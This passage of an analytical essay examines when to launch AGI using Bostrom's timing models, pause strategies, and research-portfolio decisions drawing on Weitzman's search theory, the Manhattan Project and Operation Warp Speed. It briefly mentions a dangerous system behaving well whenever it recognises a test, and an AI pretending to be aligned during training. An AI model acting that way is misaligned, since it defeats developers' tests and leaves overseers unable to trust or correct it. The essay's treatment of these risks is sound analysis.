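| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
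| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If life after launch were ten times as good, the best delay at a 3% discount rate would be 4.1 years. But however good life after launch might be, waiting would still be better when the risk is above about 34%, given the same discount rate and rate of safety progress, because research improves the odds of success faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

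Bostrom also allows for people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He uses estimates from health economics, which suggest people are only mildly averse to gambling with years of life. When life after launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, this adjustment lengthens the wait in the 50% case from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even then, the launch has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The estimates are weak evidence about such a gamble, since nobody has had to choose between an ordinary lifespan and one of many centuries.

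### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic model assumes that AGI is ready to launch today and that safety progress is constant. Bostrom's staged model drops both assumptions. In the first phase, AGI does not exist yet, and researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, developers have a system they could launch, but they hold it back while researchers test it. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of this phase, because researchers can now examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems.

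In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls 10% a year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at the following yearly rates:

- 70% for the first 3.6 months
- 25% for the next year
- 10% for the five years after that
- 2% from then on

If the risk of a launch today is 50%, it will be about 30% when AGI arrives. The first 3.6 months of the pause then reduce it to 21%, a reduction that would have taken three and a half years of research at the earlier rate. Another year of pausing reduces it to 15%. The best plan is to launch then, after a pause of 1.3 years in total.

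If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, they should reach it immediately, pause for about four years and launch 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks it is also more practical, since competition and technical difficulty largely determine when AGI arrives, while company leaders or governments may be able to choose how long to delay its launch.

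The precise lengths of these pauses mean little, because many of the best pauses in Bostrom's table last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where he assumed that progress slows down. The model also assumes that developers can keep a dangerous system for years without anyone stealing it, launching it or losing control of it. Bostrom recognises that the world may become more dangerous once such systems exist. If death rates doubled, the best pause in the same scenario would stay at 1.3 years for an initial risk of 50% but fall from 3.0 to 1.3 years for one of 80%.

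The case for hurrying is much weaker for anyone who doubts that there will be a windfall. If alignment depends on serial theoretical work of the kind Soares describes, having the finished system may not speed up that work much, and reaching AGI early would take away years that the work needs.

### Replacing a date with a policy

Planners who can test the system as they go don't have to choose a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the system's risk when AGI arrives is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk p fails the test with probability p.

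At the first test, the average risk is 40%. The estimate falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The developers decide after each result whether to launch, so they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. When AGI is five years away, the expected pause ranges from under five months for a system that began with a 1% risk to 5.6 years for one that began at 99%.

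In that scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years while the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better on average in both cases, but only by 2% to 3%, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

A perfect test would help much more, because developers would know as soon as the research had succeeded and could launch then instead of guessing a date. With a background hazard of 2.5%, their chance of a good outcome would rise from 29% to 36% for Fast and from 32% to 51% for Slow. At a hazard of 5%, the test would change which programme is better. Fast is ahead by 23% to 19% without it, but Slow is ahead by 36% to 33% with it. Slow gains more because its success dates are more spread out, so a guessed date is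 more often badly wrong.

Real tests may be less reliable than Bostrom assumes. A dangerous system that recognised a test could behave well until its launch, and the developers would then learn nothing from the tests it passed. Bostrom also points out that testing helps only if developers are willing to act on a failure.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most common objection is that the model does not count future generations. One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have risked human extinction for a small chance at immortality. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete moral theory, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one, and that philosophers can study the parts separately. His 2003 argument, which counts future people fully, supports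 much longer delays.

Bostrom also argues that governments are closer to the person-affecting view than to one that gives all possible future people equal weight, since they spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. Critics answer that governments make rules on climate change and nuclear waste with decades or centuries in mind. They add that people can care less about the future than about themselves and still care a great deal about whether humanity has one. Both points seem right, but the second matters more here. The model gives humanity's survival no weight, so adding even a modest weight could greatly lengthen the best delay.

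A second dispute concerns the 97% threshold, which depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Some people also think that life beyond about 70 adds little value. Bostrom agrees that if they were right, the best delay would be considerably longer, but he thinks they hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

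The threshold also depends on the assumption that nothing worse than death can happen. Some critics worry that a partly successful launch could leave a few people with absolute power over everyone else. The threshold would fall to 88% if one failure in ten were as bad as success is good, and to 49% if every failure were that bad. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would let people accept an even higher chance of misalignment.

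Other critics complain that he does not estimate the chance of extending life without superintelligence. He does consider a case in which death rates fall to 1/1400 a year as soon as AGI arrives but before anyone launches it. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.1 years. In reply to a related comment, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said such progress has been slow so far.

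Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may want their children to flourish, the world to continue, or society to remain something they can understand. Bostrom answers that concern for one's children is a reason to wait, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He leaves the world's survival to a separate analysis of extinction risk, and he expects AI to explain the world better than anyone does now.

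People's interests conflict even if they care only about years of life. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 10 years left to live should want a delay of about four months, and someone with 60 years left, almost 13 years. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

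In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody would have asked these people. He argues that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. If so, the model misrepresents their preferences, and a launch based on it would be extremely paternalistic. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population, though not necessarily everyone, should consent first.

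Bostrom replied to a similar criticism of his surgery analogy that a patient makes the final decision about an operation but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that people can likewise analyse a launch without settling who should decide on it. This defends the analysis but doesn't answer Häggström's demand for consent, because a patient can avoid surgery by refusing it, while a single launch would expose everyone, even those who objected.

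Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to deny responsibility, because Bostrom could tell anyone upset by his conclusions that he was only showing where the person-affecting view leads. Another critic predicted that people would quote the paper's memorable phrases in favour of speed, even though it says that it supports no particular policy. Bostrom said that was plausible. A fair quotation would at least include the paper's assumptions.

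### Growth against extinction

In a related 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of human extinction in every year of use. The planner therefore chooses when to stop using AI, rather than when to launch it. As Bostrom reports, Jones found that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

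A simple example shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and growth stops when people switch the AI off. One more year of use raises all future income by 10% but puts the whole future at a 1% risk. It is worth it as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's income. Say they value it at six times at first, and that this multiple rises as they get richer:

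- If each 1% rise in income lowers the value of an extra dollar by 1%, people should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction in total.
- If each 1% rise lowers it by 2%, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of just over 4%.

In the second case, people soon become rich enough that more money is not worth risking their lives for. But Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way as extra income. His results are then closer to Bostrom's, in which nearly all of the benefit is longer life. A planner who expects AI mainly to raise incomes should therefore be far more cautious than one who expects it to end ageing.

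Two other models allow for safety to improve over time. Houlden extended Jones's model in 2024 to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity is in a dangerous period because it is advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth could raise the chance of long-term survival by shortening this period, even if it increased the danger for a while. His argument holds only if richer societies spend much more on safety before the new dangers overwhelm them.

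### How a pause can backfire

All these models let the planner choose a date, but no single person or government controls when AGI arrives. Bostrom warns that a poorly run pause could leave people worse off than no pause, and lists many ways this could happen:

- *Bad timing.* A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. If nobody heeds the warnings and no disaster follows, those who gave them lose credibility.
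- *Displacement.* Work may move underground, to less careful developers or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, with less oversight and more emphasis on weapons.
- *Cheating.* Countries that sign a treaty may run secret programmes or accuse one another of doing so. Calls for a pause may also convince governments that AI is strategically vital and intensify the race.
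- *A sudden jump.* Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. People would also have had less experience of living with weaker systems.
- *Bad rules.* Regulation may add paperwork without reducing danger. Enforcing a strict ban could require a powerful system of control and push society towards totalitarianism.
- *Political reaction.* Some campaigners may become violent, while AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers. An economic slump could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.
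- *Continued exposure.* The world would face the dangers of existing AI, and of everything else, for longer without help from more advanced systems.
- *Permanence.* A short moratorium could turn into a lasting ban. People may decide each time the launch date arrives that today is too soon.

Campaigns for a pause could also do good even if they fail, for instance by increasing funding for safety research. Bostrom lists effects that a planner has to estimate, but he does not estimate how likely any of them are, so the list cannot show that pausing is a mistake.

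Suppose AGI has just arrived with a 20% risk, and a 1.3-year pause would cut this to about 10% under the staged model's assumptions. If the pause could instead backfire and double the risk to 40%, it would be worth attempting only if the chance of backfiring were below about 24%. This calculation uses Bostrom's basic measure of expected life years. Someone who also counted future generations would accept a slightly higher chance of backfiring, because the deaths during the pause would matter less in comparison.

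### A leader's pause and an enforced one

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause. A company that is six months ahead can spend six months on extra precautions and still launch first. This kind of pause needs no treaty or new regulator, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. If the case for caution is strong enough, the rival might agree to stop too. The drawback is that the pause cannot outlast the lead unless others join.

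A government moratorium can last much longer, but it brings many of the dangers he lists. He thinks it would be less likely to become permanent if officials adopted it for practical reasons than if it followed a mass movement against AI. Governments could instead allow a launch once developers meet safety standards, although such standards are hard to define precisely. An international ban with effective inspections could prevent countries from moving the work to their militaries. But a worldwide ban would leave nowhere to develop AI, which would make the ban more likely to become permanent.

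He also describes a more limited agreement, under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This could help if neither country had a lead to use up.

Under the staged model's rates, even a short lead could be valuable. A three-month pause right after AGI arrives would cut the risk by about a quarter. Amodei says American companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months. A pause of that length would cut the risk by 34% to 43%, compared with 48% for the full 1.3 years. A leader could therefore get most of the windfall without a moratorium, if the windfall exists and the lead lasts until AGI arrives.

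The slowdowns at AI companies in 2026 have been much more modest. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's limits on Astra held up particular projects while much of the companies' other work continued, so these slowdowns probably delayed AGI by less than they delayed those projects.

Both companies also slowed down before AGI. In Bostrom's staged model, a six-week delay at that stage, while risk is falling 10% a year, would cut the risk by only 1.2%, compared with about 13% just after AGI arrives. Amodei would probably dispute the 1.2% figure, since he thinks current models already misbehave in ways that teach researchers a lot. If he is right, part of the safety windfall is available now, and a company that saves its whole lead for later may miss it.

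Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, whatever its researchers have learned by then. Altman and Brockman propose making each new level of capability depend on proven safeguards, which is closer to the policy that Bostrom's testing model favours. But a company that adopted the proposal alone would still have to decide what to do if a rival caught up before the safeguards were proven.

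## Combining strategies, ordering them and deciding when to switch

A planner who has time or staff for both Fast and Slow can often do better than by choosing one of them. Suppose the deadline is 25 years away, and whether one idea is workable has no bearing on whether the other is. Slow alone then has a 59% chance of success and Fast has 40%. A team that spends 5 years on Fast and the remaining 20 on Slow has a 29% chance with Fast and a 51% chance with Slow, so its chance of at least one success is

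1 − (1 − 0.285) × (1 − 0.506) = 65%

Two full teams, one on each strategy, working at the same time would have a 75% chance of success, but they cost twice as much as one team. Most of Fast's contribution comes early. If the Fast team stopped after 5 years and the Slow team carried on, the chance would still be 71%, so the Fast team's last 20 years add less than five percentage points.

### Splitting a fixed budget

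If the planner can afford only one full team, the result of dividing it depends on how much each half slows down. The table shows the chance of at least one success by year 25, assuming that a smaller team takes proportionally longer over every stage, including Slow's preparation:

| How speed responds to staff | Half the staff on each | A fifth on Fast, the rest on Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Half the staff work at half the speed | 58% | 65% |
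| Speed grows with the square root of staff | 67% | 72% |
| A small team is as fast as a large one | 75% | 75% |

In the first row, an even split is slightly worse than putting everyone on Slow. Giving Fast a fifth of the staff for 25 years is the same amount of work as giving it the whole team for 5 years, so the chance is the same 65%. When extra staff add little speed, as in the other rows, running both strategies at once is better than taking them in turn.

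The planner may be able to do even better if only part of the work needs many people. If a handful of researchers can do Slow's five years of preparation, nearly everyone else can work on Fast during that time and then move to Slow. This plan gives almost the same 71% chance of success as two full teams that drop Fast after five years.

### When strategies fail for the same reason

These gains shrink if the two ideas share a weakness. Suppose both rest on a premise that has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, Slow is workable and Fast has a 50% chance of being workable, but neither is workable if it is false. Each strategy's own success curve stays the same, but running both at full strength gives a 69% chance of success instead of 75%. Spending 5 years on Fast before turning to Slow gives 61% instead of 65%, barely more than Slow gives alone.

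Vaccine planners faced this problem in 2020. The four most promising candidates each had an estimated 29% chance of success. If their failures had been independent, the chance that at least one would work would have been 75%. The estimated chance was only 63% because three of the four used the same technology, an inactivated virus. This example comes from D'Souza and Snyder's draft paper on the US vaccine programme, *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, which credits the estimates to *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022).

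Replacing one of those three with the best mRNA candidate raised the chance of at least one success to 66%. The mRNA candidate had only a 22% chance of succeeding on its own, but it was less likely to fail at the same time as the others. The example depends on modelled correlations, which nobody could check in advance, but the reasoning applies to any group of strategies in which one success is enough.

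In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) look for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques. They list seven conditions that could defeat a technique, such as an AI that pretends to be aligned during training, or a sudden jump in capabilities. By their assessment, three of the cheapest techniques share nearly all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three.

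Two other techniques complement each other better. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* changes the internal signals that stand for concepts such as honesty. The only listed condition that clearly threatens both is a system generalising from its alignment training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They call their analysis exploratory, and a table of yes-or-no judgements cannot show how strongly the failures are correlated. It is also not yet known whether debate works in practice.

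### What one more person adds

A researcher deciding which strategy to join should compare how much each would gain from one more person. The strategy that would gain more may be the one with the lower chance of success. Suppose the deadline is 10 years away, each strategy has a team of 50, and speed is proportional to staff. Fast has a 37% chance of succeeding by the deadline and Slow has 23%. A newcomer makes either team 2% faster, which adds 0.16 percentage points to Fast's chance but 0.76 to Slow's, because Slow's chance of success is still rising steeply at the deadline.

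Some of those extra successes would come when the other strategy had succeeded anyway. After allowing for this, the newcomer raises the chance of at least one success by 0.12 points by joining Fast and 0.48 points by joining Slow, and so should join Slow. But if Slow already had 500 people, one more would add only 0.05 points, and the newcomer should join Fast.

Researchers left to themselves may not spread out in this way. D'Souza and Snyder describe a model by the economists Hopenhayn and Squintani in which people keep moving into an area until its average return is no better than elsewhere. Each newcomer takes some successes away from people already there, so too many people end up in the most promising areas. This is a reason to look again at neglected areas, although some are neglected because they have little promise.

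### When to give up on Fast

In the 5-year plan, the team stops Fast while it could still succeed. To see when stopping makes sense, the planner has to revise the estimate that Fast is workable. If t years have passed without success,

P(workable) = 0.4e^(−t/4) / (0.6 + 0.4e^(−t/4))

The denominator is the probability of no success so far. The numerator is the probability that the idea is sound but the team has not yet succeeded. The estimated chance that the idea is sound starts at 40% and falls to 20% after 4 years without success and 8% after 8 years. Fast's hazard rate h is a quarter of the current estimate.

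Another year on Fast succeeds with a probability of about h, but this helps only if Slow would otherwise have failed. In exchange, Slow loses a year before the deadline. Let S be Slow's chance of success in the time left and s the amount that its last year contributes. The team should continue with Fast as long as

h × (1 − S) > s

At the start, h is 0.10, and another year on Fast is clearly worthwhile. By year 5, h has fallen to 0.040. Slow has 20 years left, so S is 0.51 and s is 0.020, and the two sides are almost exactly equal. The best time to switch is therefore just after year 5. The table shows what happens if the team switches at other times:

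| Years on Fast before switching | Chance that Fast is workable, if it has not succeeded | Chance of any success by year 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59% |
| 2 | 29% | 63% |
| 5 | 16% | 65% |
| 8 | 8% | 63% |
| 10 | 5% | 61% |
| 15 | 2% | 53% |
| 20 | Less than 1% | 40% |

It matters little exactly when a team switches between years 2 and 8, but a team that stays with Fast for more than about twelve years would have done better never to try it.

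The rule works only if enough time remains to finish Slow's preparation. With a 10-year deadline, a team that switches after 4 years has a 29% chance of success, compared with 37% if it stays with Fast. Switching is better only if the deadline is more than about 12.7 years away.

If there is no deadline but the planner discounts later successes at a rate r, delaying Slow by a year reduces its value by r × V, where V is Slow's discounted value. The team should continue with Fast as long as h × (1 − V) > r × V, assuming it will not return to Fast later. At any discount rate from 1% to 10%, this means switching after about 7 or 8 years. A higher rate increases the fraction of Slow's value lost with each year of delay, but it also makes Slow less valuable, and the two effects nearly cancel. The choice of rate therefore matters much less here than when the planner has to pick only one strategy.

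If the ideas share a weakness, Fast's failure is also evidence against Slow. In the example with a shared premise, 5 years without success on Fast lower the chance that Slow is workable from 80% to 72%. The best time to switch under the 25-year deadline is also earlier, at about year 4, because Fast can no longer succeed when Slow's idea is unworkable.

### Which option to test first

With a fixed 25-year deadline, a team that gives Fast 5 years and Slow 20 has the same 65% chance in either order. The order still affects how much work it takes to get there. Suppose option A costs a and succeeds with probability p, option B costs b and succeeds with probability q, and the team stops at the first success. The expected cost is a + (1 − p) × b if A comes first and b + (1 − q) × a if B does. Comparing the two shows that A should come first if

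p/a > q/b

With more than two options, the team should try them in order of their chance of success per unit of time or money spent, starting with the highest. People searching for a lost object use the same ratio to decide where to look first.

The Fast attempt has a 28.5% chance of success and takes 4.1 years on average, because it ends early if it succeeds. This gives 6.9 percentage points per year. The Slow attempt has a 50.6% chance and takes 15.6 years on average, or 3.2 points per year. Starting with Fast and switching to Slow if it fails therefore takes 15.3 years of work on average, compared with 17.6 for the reverse order. Starting with Fast is also safer if the deadline might come early.

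The ratio rule assumes that every success is worth the same. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the more general problem in which the options have different possible rewards, costs and durations, and the searcher finally keeps only the best reward found. In his example, a company wants a cheaper way of making a product and can develop two technologies:

| | Alpha | Omega |
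|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Value if developed alone, at 10% interest per period | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and better on average, yet the company should develop Omega first. Weitzman gives each option an index, called its *reservation price*. This is the guaranteed reward z that would make the company indifferent between taking it now and trying the option first, with z still available afterwards:

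z = −cost + discount factor × expected value of the larger of z and the option's reward

For Alpha, the discount factor is 1/1.1. If z lies between 55 and 100, the company would keep Alpha's reward of 100 but prefer z to the reward of 55:

z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × z)/1.1, which gives z = 55.8

Omega takes two periods, so its factor is 1/1.1²:

z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × z)/1.21, which gives z = 58.0

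Weitzman proved that the searcher should try the option with the highest index next, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the index of every option left. The company therefore begins with Omega, stops if Omega saves 240, and develops Alpha if Omega saves nothing.

Alpha's reward of 55 makes it valuable but is no reason to develop it early, since that reward will still be available if Omega fails. The reason to develop an option early is its chance of ending the search. The right order gains little here, 56.3 against 55.9. Fast is a long shot like Omega but lacks Omega's advantage, because Fast and Slow lead to the same prize. When all the rewards are equal and there is no discounting, Weitzman's index ranks options in the same order as the ratio rule.

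*Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might revise estimates during the search. Correlated options are harder to handle, but Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, the searcher should start with an option that is highly correlated with the others, because its result gives the most information about them. Correlation also makes a second strategy less useful as insurance.

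### Why a deadline breaks the index

Weitzman warned that his rule fails when there isn't time to try everything. If the company could develop only one technology, it should choose Alpha, although Omega has the higher index.

*A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where following the index works badly. The first option, available only in the first round, costs 0.99 and pays 100 with a 1% chance and 1 otherwise. The second costs 0.9899 and pays 100 with a 1% chance and nothing otherwise. Weitzman's rule starts with the second option because its index is slightly higher (1.01 against 1), and so misses the first. This gives an expected gain of 0.01, compared with 1 from taking the first option immediately. More extreme numbers can make the rule's gain an arbitrarily small fraction of the alternative.

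Qin and colleagues give a simple method that guarantees at least half the value of the best possible plan. It chooses a set of options that fit within their deadlines, fixes their order, and accepts the first reward above a threshold. They also prove that, in the worst cases, the best plan with a fixed order achieves at most about 78% of the best possible value, even when all the options share one deadline. A planner with a deadline should therefore reconsider what to try next after each result.

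### Trying several approaches at once

Weitzman's rule also assumes that the searcher tries one option at a time. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended that the US Air Force develop several designs at once when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returns to a later example of Nelson's about a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which would need $100 million and 50 months. Nelson compared different numbers of simultaneous prototypes, and Scherer added the option of trying up to three in turn:

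| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because it reduces the chance of having to finish a poor design. Trying prototypes one after another is cheapest but slowest. It saves $7.6 million compared with building two at once but takes about 15 months longer, so it is the better plan only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. If a month's delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best of the four plans.

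Planners can also combine the two approaches by running several projects at once and starting another round only if they all fail. Scherer calculated the best plan for a planner who has six rounds and wants a 95% chance of overall success, when each project has a 5% chance. The plan runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. Starting small saves money if an early project succeeds. If none does, the planner runs more projects at once because fewer rounds remain. In another set of calculations, adding a second round raised profits substantially, but further rounds added little.

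### How two urgent programmes handled the choice

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of parallel research. According to Scherer, US officials began with five ways of producing the nuclear material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, argued that the methods looked equally promising but some might take six months or a year longer than others, so officials who dropped some of them might unknowingly keep a slower one. The centrifuge had been one of the two favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled its production plant eleven months later because the method had proved intractable.

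Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, describes how the Los Alamos laboratory chose a design for its plutonium bomb. The laboratory gave priority to a "gun" that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, while a small group worked on implosion as a backup. In April 1944, the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to undergo spontaneous fission at five times the rate of earlier samples, which would set off the reaction in the gun too soon. Further measurements confirmed the result by July. Within two weeks, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, dropped the plutonium gun and moved resources to implosion. The team successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later.

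The switch was quick partly because the small backup group had already made important findings. In 1944, the project's leaders also revived thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that they had rejected as unpromising, and used its slightly enriched output to feed their other plants. Lenfle argues that planners can combine parallel approaches or add new ones, as well as picking a winner. A discarded strategy may therefore still be useful as part of another.

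Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, supported several vaccines at once. General Gustave Perna, one of its leaders, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that it planned to back two vaccines on each of four technologies. It ended up supporting six, and GAO (2021), the US government's audit office, found that five of them had entered the last phase of trials by 30 January 2021. Developing the vaccines one after another would have been cheaper, but even at one year each, the fourth would have arrived after four years.

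Some economists wanted 15 to 20 vaccine candidates at a cost of $70 billion. D'Souza and Snyder report that the last candidates on such a list had only an 8% or 9% chance of working and would have added less than half a percentage point to the chance of at least one success. But if a vaccine prevents a trillion dollars of losses, raising that chance by even a tenth of a percentage point is worth a billion dollars.

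Both programmes are famous successes with enormous budgets, and a war or a pandemic made delay obviously harmful. Los Alamos also had a measurement that showed beyond doubt that the plutonium gun would fail. These cases are good evidence that a programme can switch quickly when it has a clear test and a backup already under way, but not of how promptly ordinary research teams give up on a failing approach, since most teams have neither.

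### Signs that a team is staying too long

A team can keep an unworkable strategy going by setting milestones that don't require the strategy to work. Suppose Fast has a 20% chance of being workable after 4 years without success, and the team then gives an impressive demonstration. If an unworkable project would have been just as likely to manage the demonstration as a workable one, the estimate should stay at 20%. If 90% of workable projects but only 30% of unworkable ones would manage it, success raises the estimate to 43% and failure lowers it to 3%. Before the work starts, the funder should ask how often a project with a fatal flaw would reach the milestone.

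Another warning sign is a team presenting an old project as new. After 4 years without success, the team may change its name, leader or software and claim a 40% chance of success. If the central idea is the same, the 4 years still count, and the chance is 20%. Someone outside the team should keep the record of years spent, since people tend to be optimistic when forecasting their own projects.

The funder may also keep postponing the slow strategy for one more fast attempt. This can be the right decision if each attempt rests on a new and unrelated idea as good as Fast's. Two such attempts of 5 years each, followed by 15 years of Slow, have a 69% chance of success by year 25, which is better than one attempt followed by Slow. But if the second attempt only reworks the first idea, the chance is 61%, and after a third it is 53%. The funder should therefore ask what the next attempt would do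 differently if the last one failed because its idea was wrong. Meanwhile, a few people can begin Slow's preparation, so that another fast attempt no longer delays the earliest date Slow can succeed.
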